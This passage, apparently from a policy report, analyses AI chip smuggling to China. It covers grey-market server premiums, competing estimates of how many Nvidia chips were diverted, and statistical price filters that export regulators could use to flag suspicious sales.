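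The formula's upper limit on tolerable risk can be too low in one case. The formula assumes that a failed shipment is worth nothing, but a nervous freight company may send a shipment back instead of handing it to the authorities, and the smuggler can then resell it. If a failed shipment still brings in half the purchase price on average, the July 2025 limit rises from one third to one half.

The share of servers the authorities were seizing could have been far below one third, perhaps 1%, with smugglers keeping most of the price difference as profit. In a very competitive market, new smugglers would enter and push the premium down until it only just covered costs and risk, so its size would give some indication of the risk. But competition may be weak, because this trade depends on finding a reseller willing to lie and a server builder willing to sell. One Chinese data-centre operator complained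 to the Financial Times that export controls mainly created inefficiency and huge profits for middlemen.

The calculation is more useful for judging what enforcement would have to achieve. To make the trade unprofitable through seizures alone, the authorities would have to stop more than a third of shipments at a 50% premium and nearly half at April 2026 prices, though smugglers' other costs would lower these thresholds. Enforcement that reduces supply raises the price, which increases the reward for anyone still able to deliver. It can still succeed, because fewer people may be willing or able to take part at any price, but each additional smuggler is harder to deter with seizures. Criminal penalties, which raise F, have this weakness to a lesser degree.

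### Several causes of a rising premium

People often treat the grey-market price as a measure of enforcement, on the theory that chips become more expensive when smuggling becomes harder. The 2026 price rise seems to fit this theory. In March, US prosecutors brought the Super Micro case, and authorities in Taiwan and Malaysia opened their own investigations. According to Pan and colleagues' four sources, B300 prices had been climbing since early in the year and rose sharply once the grey market came under pressure.

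But the same sources also pointed to strong demand. Pan and colleagues cite a finding by the investment bank Morgan Stanley that the Chinese AI developers MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen reported processing up to six or seven times as many tokens (short pieces of text) in February and March as in December. Such demand would raise prices even if smugglers were delivering as many servers as ever.

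The Chinese government also contributed to the rising premium. After Washington approved H200 exports, Beijing told its customs officers to stop the chips at the border, according to Tom's Hardware. Some companies that might have bought H200s legally presumably turned to smuggled B300s instead. A regulator in Washington who saw only the premium could have credited American investigators with an increase that Chinese customs officers had helped cause.

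The availability of legal chips can affect black-market sales. In April 2025 the United States stopped sales of the H20 to China, which Epoch AI considers an incentive to smuggle, and in May dealers began selling B200 servers in quantity. In July the Trump administration said it would allow H20 sales again, and several distributors told the Financial Times that their black-market sales dropped noticeably. Both changes could have happened without any change in how well smugglers were being caught.

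Sales volumes would help to separate these causes. Prices rise both when demand grows and when enforcement cuts supply, but dealers sell more servers in the first case and fewer in the second. In the early summer of 2025, the price of a B200 server fell from over 4 million yuan to 3.5 million or less, while one large dealer received at least two shipments of a few hundred servers each. That looks like growing supply. The fall in sales after the H20 announcement looks like weaker demand. However, reliable figures for volumes are even scarcer than reliable prices, and nobody publishes a monthly count of smuggled servers.

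Comparing Chinese prices with prices elsewhere can at least account for the causes that affect every country. Liquid Compute, a New York startup building an exchange for computing capacity, tracks the rents charged by more than 200 data-centre companies. Its index put the rent for one B300 at $4.55 an hour in November 2025 and $7.72 at the end of October 2026, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). So B300s had become scarce everywhere, and part of the rise in Chinese prices would have happened without export controls.

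The premium compares Chinese prices with American ones, so it accounts for the shortage only if the American price reflects it. That price rose by 10% between late 2025 and April 2026, but an American buyer may still have had to wait months for a server or pay a reseller more than the usual price. Grey-market dealers offer servers for immediate collection, so some of the premium may be what buyers anywhere would pay to avoid the wait.

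The events of November 2026 complicate the comparison further. Early in the month, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). BIS then restricted remote access, and sellers began offering thousands of B300s meant for data centres that would have served Chinese companies (Stan, 2026, *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). Chinese companies that lose their rented capacity abroad have more reason to buy servers at home, which pushes Chinese prices up, while unwanted servers elsewhere push foreign prices down. These changes widen the premium without showing that smuggling has become harder, and they give smugglers cheaper supply and more eager customers.

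The effect abroad has been small so far. Liquid Compute's index fell by 7%, to $7.19 an hour, between the end of October and 24 November. The company's chief executive, Ronit Jain, linked the decline to data centres in Asia looking for American customers, but said that rents had begun to fall during October, before BIS announced the rule.

### When restricted chips were cheaper in China

A low premium is also hard to interpret. In 2024 the Financial Times found four small Chinese cloud companies renting out servers with eight A100s for about $6 an hour, compared with around $10 an hour for the same kind of server in the United States. By that measure the premium was minus 40%, even though American companies had not been allowed to send A100s to China since 2022.

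TechRadar's *Report claims renting slower Nvidia AI GPUs is cheaper in China* attributes the low rents largely to smuggled supply. This is plausible, as dealers were selling A100s openly in Shenzhen and online. A regulator who watched only for high prices would have missed the most worrying situation, in which the country had so many restricted chips that their owners had to compete for customers.

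There are other explanations, though. The A100 had been on sale for about two years before the controls, so some of the rented machines must have reached China legally. Demand may also have been weak. A company that already owns a server is better off renting it out at any price above the cost of electricity and upkeep than leaving it idle. If customers had moved on to newer chips, or the small companies had bought more servers than they could fill, rents would have fallen wherever the servers came from.

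Rental prices also depend on the supplier. Large Chinese cloud companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which try to avoid smuggled chips, charged rates comparable to the $15 to $32 an hour at Amazon Web Services. Their customers were paying for reliability and legal safety as well as computing. Rents can therefore be cited as evidence of either abundance or scarcity, depending on whether they come from small companies or from large ones such as Alibaba. A100s also often cost slightly more to buy in China than abroad.

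By June 2026 the discount had disappeared, and the Financial Times found that rents in China matched or exceeded American ones. But rents had not kept up with purchase prices. Pan and colleagues reported rents of up to 190,000 yuan a month on one-year contracts. If this was for a B300 server, the rent was about $4.76 per chip per hour, close to the worldwide figure in Liquid Compute's index the previous November. A buyer who paid 7 million yuan for the server would need 37 months of such rent to recover the price, before paying for electricity. In the United States, the buyer of a $550,000 server would need about 21 months at the index's lowest figure, $4.55.

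One likely reason for the difference is that Chinese companies could still rent chips in foreign data centres, which limited rents in China. Buyers who wanted to keep a server in China had no such alternative. Purchase prices are therefore better evidence about smuggling than rents, although they also depend on what buyers expect rents to be over the next few years. The November 2026 rule should narrow the difference by making foreign capacity harder to rent.

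### Studies of arms embargoes and Russian imports

Economists have used prices to study other kinds of forbidden trade. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western countries stopped selling it certain goods because of their military uses. The Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies compared China's exports of these goods to Russia with its exports of similar goods to other countries, using unit values from Chinese customs data as a stand-in for prices. Between 2021 and 2024, prices rose by an average of 87% for the controlled goods going to Russia, against 9% for the other destinations.

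The comparison with other countries is the main strength of this design, because an increase in Chinese wages or the price of steel would affect all buyers and so appear in both numbers. Dividing 1.87 by 1.09 gives a relative increase of about 72% that is specific to Russia. However, a single customs code covers many products. If Russian buyers switched from simple components to sophisticated ones under the same code, the unit value would rise even if nobody paid more for the same product.

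The same method would work less well for AI chips. Chinese firms selling to Russia mostly have no reason to hide the sale from Chinese customs, since Chinese law often permits it. But if a smuggler declares a server as tea, the customs record contains no useful unit value for the server. The Russian result also has the same limitation as the chip premium. It is good evidence that the controls made goods more expensive for Russia, but it does not show how many goods got through or how much of the price increase came from stronger Russian demand.

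*Detecting Illegal Arms Trade* (DellaVigna and La Ferrara, 2010) examines how weapons manufacturers' share prices reacted to events that suddenly made conflicts more or less intense in countries under arms embargoes. If a manufacturer obeys the embargo, worse fighting should leave its share price unchanged or lower it, because the embargo will probably last longer and delay any return to legal sales. But worse fighting means more business for a manufacturer that is secretly supplying the war, and investors who know or suspect this will bid its shares up.

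They found no significant effect across all companies together. But they found a large positive share-price reaction among companies based in countries where illegal arms sales were likely to have milder legal and reputational consequences, which is where one would expect to find violators. They also identified individual companies whose shares moved in the direction that would suggest illegal sales.

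This study could single out companies because each has its own share price, but its results are leads rather than proof. Investors may be wrong about who is breaking an embargo, and about five of every hundred innocent companies tested at the usual 5% significance level will look suspicious by chance. The method would also miss most of the people who divert AI chips, because front companies and small resellers have no listed shares. Nvidia and the large server builders do, but their legal sales are so much bigger that news about smuggling could move their shares for other reasons, such as fear of prosecution or of stricter rules.

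### From a market price to a seller

Grey-market prices can help a regulator choose which products and periods to examine. B300 servers sold in early 2026 deserve more attention than those sold in late 2025, because the reward for diverting one grew from tens of thousands of dollars to more than $400,000. The price of A100 servers is a much weaker reason to investigate, because so many of those chips were in China before the controls. When a premium jumps in the same month as a new American rule or a Chinese customs order, investigators can also look for unusual orders around that time.

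The grey-market premium does not help identify which resellers to investigate, because it is the same for all of them. If a hundred resellers in Southeast Asia bought B300 servers in March 2026, they all faced the same price in Shenzhen and the same temptation to divert the servers. Most may still have delivered them where they said they would.

The Financial Times used contracts and company filings to identify a major seller of B200 servers, a Chinese company whose name translates as "Gate of the Era". The company was founded in February 2025, a few months before it began selling the servers. At its previous registered address, reporters found a property investment firm that had moved in over two years earlier and denied any link to the dealer. The records identified only a dealer inside China, so investigators would still have to trace the servers back to the companies that bought them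 abroad to find the exporter that had broken American law.

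## How many chips are diverted

The grey-market price of a server shows how much a smuggler could earn on it, but not how many servers are smuggled. Nobody has a count, so researchers have estimated the total in two ways. One is to add up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were diverted, subtract those from reports that are probably false, and scale up the result to allow for undiscovered cases. The other is to multiply the number of Chinese dealers by the number of restricted chips each sells in a year. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate trade and then reach a buyer in China, so the two totals should be similar.

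The research organisation Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate, *Diversion and resale*, in April 2026. It measures smuggling in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing capacity. An A100 counts as about 0.3 and a B200 as about 2.5. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China by the end of 2025. It excludes servers diverted to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries and computing power that Chinese companies rented abroad.

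### Adding up the allegations

Epoch AI listed twelve cases from indictments and press investigations, involving a total of about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The smallest case involved a student with six A100s. The Super Micro case accounts for 141,000 H100-equivalents and the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, for 111,000, together 89% of the total. Both cases were still allegations when Epoch AI published its estimate.

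Epoch AI then discounted the allegations by assuming that reports are about 80% accurate overall, with a 90% interval from 61% to 94%, and added separate ranges for the two big cases. Prosecutors say the Super Micro defendants sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, but the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China. Epoch AI used a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for this case, and zero to 50,000 chips for Megaspeed.

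The last step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of smuggled computing capacity that has been discovered. Epoch AI's central assumption is about 25%, so for every unit of smuggled capacity in a known case, three more went undetected. The resulting median estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

### How much depends on the detection rate

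Working backwards, a total of 530,000 and a detection rate of 25% imply that about 132,500 H100-equivalents remained after the discounts, less than half of the original allegations. This is approximate, because Epoch AI ran thousands of simulations with different values instead of doing one division. But it is close enough to show what happens when only the detection rate changes:

| Assumed detection rate | Implied total, in H100-equivalents |
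|---|---|
| 10% | 1,325,000 |
| 25% | 530,000 |
| 60% | 221,000 |
| 80% | 166,000 |

The answer is eight times as large at 10% as at 80%, with exactly the same evidence.

Epoch AI's main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80% for this rate, but a note gives 10% to 60%, with a median of 24.5%. The note probably matches the model. Epoch AI uses lognormal distributions elsewhere, and the median of a lognormal distribution is the square root of the product of the interval's two ends. That is 24.5% for 10% and 60%, but 28% for 10% and 80%. The discrepancy makes little difference to the central estimate but more to the low end, where the implied total is 221,000 with the 60% limit and 166,000 with the 80% limit.

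Neither range comes from data on chips. Epoch AI drew on research into tax evasion, where about 25% is detected, and corporate fraud, where about 33% is. It argues that smuggled chips are easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender once can expose years of earlier shipments. That is a sensible reason to choose a higher rate than for drug seizures, but it doesn't establish what the rate is.

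A single detection rate for all cases is also questionable. A scheme that moves billions of dollars' worth of servers involves many people and leaves a lot of paperwork, so investigators are probably more likely to find it than a dealer who moves ten servers. At a uniform 25% rate, the 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents imply a total of 1.13 million before any discounts. If investigators instead find 80% of the capacity in giant schemes and 10% in small ones, the total is about 615,000. The 80% and 10% rates are invented, but so far nobody has evidence for better ones.

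### Counting the sellers

Epoch AI's second method borrows heavily from CNAS, which started from a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report. The Journal found about 70 distributors advertising restricted Nvidia chips online and spoke to 25 of them. CNAS assumed that the true number of sellers could be half or double the reported 70, and used a 90% interval of 38 to 150. For each seller's volume, it used a range of 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year.

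Multiplying the two low figures gives fewer than 8,000 chips a year, and multiplying the two high ones gives 1.8 million. A middle case of 75 sellers, each selling about 1,560 chips a year (the geometric mean of the low and high volumes), gives 117,000.

The volume per seller is the weakest number here. CNAS averaged the press reports and got about 200 chips per seller a year, and 70 sellers of that size would handle only 14,000 chips. CNAS used that average as the bottom of its range because reporters had also found single deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because bigger smugglers might have avoided the press. Most of the estimated total therefore comes from an unknown number of large sellers.

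Epoch AI kept the CNAS figures for 2024 and made several changes for 2025. It widened the range for the number of sellers to between 20 and 200 because there was less reporting. For the H20 ban of April to July 2025, it allowed for sellers handling up to 40,000 chips a year, to include dealers as large as Gate of the Era. It also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers whom journalists could find, and scaled up the total to cover the rest. The seller model's median estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

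### Why the combined estimate looks more certain

The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It is closer to the other method's median of 700,000 than to the diversion method's 530,000, even though Epoch AI gave the diversion method more weight. This is because Epoch AI averaged the two methods' results within each simulation instead of averaging their medians. Either method occasionally produces a very large total, which raises the average for that simulation.

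Averaging also narrowed the interval. The combined lower limit of 290,000 is higher than either method's own, because two separate simulations are unlikely to both come out very low. The narrower interval is justified only if the methods' errors are unrelated. If journalists have exaggerated the trade, the figures from both the list of cases and the seller volumes are too high, and the true uncertainty is wider than the published interval.

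Epoch AI considers it almost certain that more than 300,000 H100-equivalents reached China. The combined model roughly supports this, but the diversion model alone does not, since one in twenty of its simulations fell below 180,000.

### CNAS and ChinaTalk

CNAS's own median estimate, from June 2025, is that about 140,000 chips were diverted in 2024, with a 90% interval from about 17,000 to nearly 800,000. The dealers described above account for most of the estimate. CNAS also modelled a second route, in which one to ten cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia each order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and divert between 40% and 99% of them. It put the chance that this route was in use at 20%. In October 2023 the same researchers had estimated a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024, so their median has risen about elevenfold.

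CNAS's 132 marketplace listings, 57 for servers and 75 for separate cards, are a partial check on the seller model. CNAS's figure of about 100,000 H100s in stock comes from assuming an average of 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing, which gives 98,400. Only some listings on one of the three sites included a quantity, and CNAS applied their averages to all the others. The figure is also the stock in December 2024, not a year's sales. CNAS treats the listings mainly as evidence that the market exists. It expects that some are fake and that the largest deals never appear online.

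ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in spring 2026, added 312,000 H100-equivalents for 2025, from its own simulation, to CNAS's estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024, for a total of 452,000. It counted every 2024 chip as a full H100, but about a third of the chips in CNAS's model were A100s. Epoch AI therefore converts the CNAS figure to 103,000 H100-equivalents, which lowers the total to 415,000. ChinaTalk also added together the low ends of the two years' intervals, and likewise the high ends, to get a range of 193,500 to 1,345,000, which is too wide unless both years' estimates are wrong in the same direction.

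ChinaTalk raised its 2025 median estimate by 30%, from 240,000, after news of the Super Micro case. The estimate will probably change again, since a single indictment changed it this much.

| Estimate | Period | Median, chips | Median, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 | About 103,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | About 378,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | About 466,000 | About 660,000 |

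The three estimates share much of their evidence, so they do not independently confirm one another. ChinaTalk uses CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI's seller model uses CNAS's ranges. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both rely on the Super Micro indictment and the Financial Times' report of $1 billion in smuggled chips. All three estimates depend, directly or through CNAS, on the same few investigations from the summer of 2024. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee cited eight smuggling networks that had each completed deals worth more than $100 million, but its source, The Information, is also one of CNAS's. Since April 2026, Epoch AI's widely used data on chip ownership have included its smuggling estimate, according to its *Changelog* (2026), so later studies that use those data will also depend on that estimate.

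ChinaTalk compared its estimate of China's AI computing capacity with a separate calculation of how much computing China's AI models need, and both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. But smuggled chips are only about 16% of that total, which also includes legal imports, Chinese-made chips and rented foreign capacity. If the smuggled amount were twice as large, the total would still be well inside ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

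### Evidence from trade records

Customs statistics depend less on press reports. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, also published by Epoch AI, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's figures for the Super Micro case imply a price of roughly $31,000 per chip, at which the $3.2 billion gap would be about 100,000 chips. Some of the gap could come from lawful trade, because China generally attributes imports to the country of origin. A server made in Malaysia and lawfully sold through Hong Kong could therefore appear in China's figures as an import from Malaysia without appearing in Malaysia's figures as an export to China.

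Counting individual shipments gives far smaller numbers. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, about 0.5% of the value alleged in the Super Micro case alone. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. It counted only chips named in the documents it reviewed, and says that its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

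### Estimates that include 2026

Figures that include 2026 are rougher. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), an update by one of the CNAS researchers, cites a report that former Megaspeed executive Alice Huang helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, worth at least $7.5 billion. If that is right, this one network handled more chips than all twelve cases on Epoch AI's list. But the report relies on two people who know Alice Huang, and its chip count may overlap with Megaspeed's purchases.

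Other news would lower the total. Nvidia now says it has identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips, including those it could not find in an earlier audit. Removing Megaspeed from Epoch AI's list would subtract about 55,000 H100-equivalents, using the middle of the allowed range. Multiplying that by 80% for accuracy and dividing by the 25% detection rate would lower the diversion estimate by nearly 180,000.

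On 4 December, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimated in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. The estimate uses data from their research firm, SemiAnalysis. If each chip needs 1.25 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would run 1.2 million chips. At 2 kilowatts, which is more realistic for the newest models, it would run 750,000. Both numbers are well above Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 chips through 2025, but only 1.2 million is outside its 90% interval. The SemiAnalysis estimate is also almost a year more recent.

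### Nvidia's change of position

Nvidia long disputed that there was any diversion to estimate. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) quotes its chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying in May 2025, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He pointed out that one of the company's Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes and could not fit in a backpack. But smugglers can use air freight, and most of the servers they deal in are much smaller. By then, Singapore had already charged three men over servers worth $390 million, and several news organisations had interviewed dealers.

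According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors in Florida told a court that a fake property company had helped ship 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 separate H200s. Cases like this prove that diversion happens, but they are little help in estimating its scale.

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He attributed the smuggling to a complicated supply chain (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026).

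Huang (2026) limited this admission in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, maintaining that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. Nvidia and its critics therefore now agree that diversion occurs, but they still disagree about how much Nvidia knew, which affects its legal liability. Huang did not estimate how many chips had been diverted.

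### From a total to a base rate

A regulator who screens sales needs to know the base rate, which is the share of sales that are diverted. Dividing the smuggled total by everything sold gives a rough first estimate. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI figure of 20 million H100-equivalents for the world's leading chip designers. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled is 3.3% of that, and its 90% interval runs from about 1.5% to 8%.

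That denominator includes huge direct sales to American cloud companies, which are not the main suspects. The base rate could be much higher among resellers in Southeast Asia. If, for example, 2 million H100-equivalents went through those firms, including half of the 660,000 smuggled, the rate would be 16.5%. Calculating the real rate would require knowing how many chips were shipped to each region, and billing data are a poor substitute. CNAS cites Singapore's 18% share of Nvidia's 2024 revenue as a sign of diversion, but many of the customers billed there are American.

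The share of chips diverted can also differ greatly from the share of transactions that involve diversion. If 1,000 sales contain 100,000 chips and smugglers divert 3,000 of them, the share of chips diverted is 3%. The share of transactions would be 0.1% if all 3,000 chips were in one order, but 37.5% if smugglers bought them in 375 orders of one eight-chip server each. A regulator deciding how many licence applications to investigate needs the share of transactions, which none of the published estimates provides.

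The known cases suggest that both patterns exist. Two companies account for most of the capacity on Epoch AI's list, while the 50 shipments that C4ADS found averaged $268,000 each, less than the price of many AI servers. But we can't tell from these cases how common each pattern is, because investigators and journalists picked them for looking suspicious or important. BIS could better estimate the diversion rate by choosing past sales at random and checking where the chips are now. If it checked 300 sales and found six diverted, the estimated rate would be about 2% of transactions, with a 95% interval from roughly 1% to 4%.

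## Checking the price of an individual sale

A regulator who compares the price on each invoice with the normal price of the same servers could miss a diverted sale, because a front company can pay the normal price and make its profit when it resells them. In April 2026, a front company could have bought an eight-chip B300 server for about $550,000, like any other customer, and sold it in China for about $1 million.

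### Where a diverter's profit appears

Accounts of the known cases give little sign that diverters overpay when they buy from server builders. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* describes an American reseller's order from December 2023 for 232 servers, supposedly for a company in Thailand. Prosecutors say the real destination was China. The order came to $61,788,560, or $266,330 a server. The manufacturer, probably Super Micro, grew suspicious because the emails about the order included a company based in China but not the Thai company. Nvidia's staff had doubts too, so the manufacturer put the order on hold and refunded a part payment. BIS learned of the scheme from an anonymous tip with screenshots of emails. None of the reasons CRN reports for suspicion concerned the price.

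The profit in such a scheme comes from the Chinese customer. CNAS describes another deal in which a company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s through a Malaysian broker for $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. If the servers in the Thai order held eight H100s each, they cost about $33,300 a chip. The Chinese company's price was 50% higher, as one would expect if it included a smuggler's margin, but the deals were unrelated and may have included different equipment.

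Buyers with inside help have even less reason to overpay, because false paperwork may be enough to get them scarce servers. In the larger Super Micro case, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the defendants and executives at the front company prepared false records naming that company as the end user, so that Super Micro would approve the allocation of servers.

Taiwanese prosecutors brought a similar case in August 2026, charging nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). The group allegedly made a profit of more than NT$600 million by reselling 74 B300 servers to China, according to SETN's *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億*. That is a profit of about NT$8 million per server, or roughly $260,000 at NT$31 to the US dollar. Investigators came across the scheme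 while working on a drug case.

An abnormal price is more likely further down the sales chain. A reseller who guesses that a customer is buying for China can demand a share of the profit. During a shortage, a buyer with a Chinese customer waiting can also outbid everybody else. Large builders seem to ration scarce servers instead of auctioning them, so such bidding would mostly affect small resellers and the market for used machines.

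Some resales also appear in trade data. C4ADS, working with the New York Times, found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers with restricted Nvidia chips from Taiwan and also sent similar hardware onward. An analyst could compare the values such a company declares for its imports and re-exports. However, once the records show a server going to a prohibited buyer, the shipment is much better evidence than the price. Price is most useful when the buyer is a front company and the destination still looks lawful.

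Payment terms can be unusual even when the price is not. A front company with no credit history may pay the full amount months before delivery. Sellers often ask new customers to prepay, so prepayment alone is weak evidence of diversion. It is more suspicious if the money came from a company that has no part in the sale, but investigators need the bank records as well as the invoice to discover that. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on using 5G networks to authorise chips, points out that investigators in recent cases reconstructed diversion from shipping and payment records, but only months or years later. One of these cases involves the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. An indictment alleges that more than $300 million worth of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false end-user paperwork.

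A diverter may also declare a customs value far below the invoice price. Customs investigators already look for low values, because importers who understate a price pay less duty. According to *Central subspace data depth* (2026), the European Union's Joint Research Centre and anti-fraud office estimate fair prices for imports and look for outliers, especially low ones. A smuggler has another reason to understate the value, because $20,000 worth of "computer parts" attracts less attention than a $550,000 AI server.

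Declared values are hard to judge without knowing exactly what was in the shipment. The investigative group AEOW/INPACT (2025) found export records for six shipments of A100s and H100s to two Chinese companies, with a total declared value of $642,060. The average of $107,000 per shipment would be reasonable for three or four separate H100 cards, but far too low for a new eight-chip server.

### Predicting what a server should cost

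To recognise an abnormal price, a regulator first has to predict the normal one. It can do this with regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome. A suitable equation would be:

log(price per server) = a + model + configuration + b × log(quantity) + month + region + support + e

The constant a sets the general price level, and b measures the volume discount. Each word in the equation stands for an adjustment estimated from past sales, such as the difference between March and January prices. Because the equation uses logarithms, the adjustments work as percentages, so a support contract might add 8% to the price of any server. The residual, e, is the part of the price that the other terms don't explain. The analyst calculates the residual for every new sale and examines the largest ones, both positive and negative.

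Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that a single B300 server without support cost $540,000 in January, and that prices had risen 5% by March. Support adds 8%, and each doubling of the quantity takes off 2%. The predicted March price for 16 servers without support is 540,000 × 1.05 × 0.98⁴, or about $523,000 each. Most ordinary sales are within 7% of the prediction. Three sales that month look like this:

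| | Sale A | Sale B | Sale C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| Support contract | No | Yes | No |
| Predicted price per server | $523,000 | $588,000 | $523,000 |
| Invoiced price per server | $720,000 | $790,000 | $525,000 |
| Difference | +38% | +34% | Less than 1% |

Sales A and B both stand out. The itemised invoice for sale B includes $760,000 worth of network switches, cables and storage, or $190,000 per server. Without them the price is $600,000, only 2% above the prediction, and the analyst can drop the case. The invoice for sale A lists no extra equipment, and the buyer is a two-month-old company that paid in full in advance. The analyst should find out where those servers went, although the buyer might just have paid more for quick delivery.

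In sale C, a front company bought 16 servers at the market price and sent them to China, so the regression does not flag the sale.

The prediction also becomes less reliable if the past sales include many diverted ones. *Robust Monitoring of Time Series with Application to Fraud Detection* (2017) describes a standard precaution used on European trade statistics. The analyst first fits the equation to the majority of the data, limiting the influence of extreme values, and then looks for large residuals. The process has to be largely automatic because anti-fraud work involves about 16,000 series of trade figures every month.

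This precaution is not enough if diversion is common in one region. If most of the buyers in a country are front companies paying 30% too much, the regression will include that premium in the region's normal price, and the regional adjustment will hide the sales the regulator wants to find. The regulator can estimate the adjustment using only customers whose servers inspectors have seen, or run the regression with and without the adjustment and look closely at any region where the results differ a lot.

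A group of sales can be more informative than a single sale. *A Parametric Framework for the Comparison of Methods of Very Robust Regression* (2014) examines 180 trade records from two firms, of the kind investigators check for false prices. On a graph, the records form two lines that overlap for small transactions and separate for large ones. No single small sale would reveal the difference, but together the records suggest that the firms price their goods differently. A regulator could compare two resellers of the same server in this way and ask why one charges more as orders get larger.

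The same paper adjusts for the number of records tested. If an analyst tests 180 honest sales and accepts a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, about two will look abnormal. The Bonferroni adjustment divides the 1% by 180, which keeps the chance of any false outlier across all 180 sales to about 1%. It also makes the test miss more of the sales that really are abnormal.

Any such model is hard to apply to AI servers. Nvidia releases new chips often, prices can change within weeks, and a reseller may handle only a few large orders a year. If BIS had just a dozen comparable sales of a new server, it could not reliably separate the effects of quantity, month, region and support on price, and would do better to compare the invoices by hand.

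### The simpler filter used against money laundering

Criminals can move money across a border by misstating the price of goods. A company that pays $1,000 for a $10 part has sent $990 abroad disguised as a payment for goods. Investigators often look for such payments with a price filter. *Flux financiers illicites fiscaux et commerciaux* (2021), from UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, defines this filter as a reference price plus or minus a margin.

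In the interquartile version, the analyst sets the limits from the prices of comparable sales. A quarter of the prices fall below the lower quartile, and another quarter fall above the upper quartile. Under the strict rule, every price outside the two quartiles is abnormal. A more lenient rule, common in statistics, extends the limits on each side by 1.5 times the distance between the quartiles. If the quartiles for a B300 server are $530,000 and $580,000, the distance is $50,000 and the margin is $75,000, so the lenient limits are $455,000 and $655,000. Sales A and B would fail this test and sale C would pass, as with the regression.

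Simon Pak and John Zdanowicz, two professors at Florida International University, turned the method into a commercial service for banks. According to Bank Systems & Technology, the service uses the past 12 months of American import and export data to calculate price ranges for trade with a particular country and with the rest of the world. The US tax authority also uses interquartile ranges, to check the prices that companies charge their own subsidiaries. For AI servers, 12 months is probably too long. The American price of a B300 server rose by 10% in a few months, so an ordinary sale in April could look expensive compared with sales from the previous autumn. A moving average, which UNCTAD suggests, would reduce this problem.

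The filter also needs a precise product description. ABAC, a business advisory council to Asia-Pacific governments, describes a trial by S&P Global Market Intelligence that checked prices in trade-finance transactions against customs data, sorted by product code and trade route. This check could work for a standard commodity, but AI servers share customs codes with ordinary computers, so the price range for those codes would be too wide to be useful.

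Nastav (2021) notes in *Tax and Commercial Illicit Financial Flows* that the filter also misses small price differences and false quantities, and cannot distinguish suspicious prices from legitimate unusual ones, such as those set by a long-term contract or in a volatile market. The limits are also calculated from the sales under suspicion. If a third of the sales in a sample are at inflated prices, the upper quartile is itself an inflated price, and the strict rule will miss many of the inflated sales.

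Although the filter has long been in use, there appears to be no published false-alarm rate based on checking which flagged sales were fraudulent. But some false alarms can be expected even if every sale is honest. Among 1,000 honest sales at different prices, the strict rule flags about 250 as too expensive and 250 as too cheap. The lenient rule flags about seven in total if the prices follow a bell curve, and usually more in real markets, where extreme prices are more common.

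*Money laundering and income tax evasion* accepts that an authority cannot inspect everything outside the range, and uses a cost-benefit calculation to decide how many audits and cargo inspections are worthwhile. A tax authority can compare the cost of an inspection with the money it expects to recover. The calculation is harder for BIS, which would have to put a value on keeping a server out of China.

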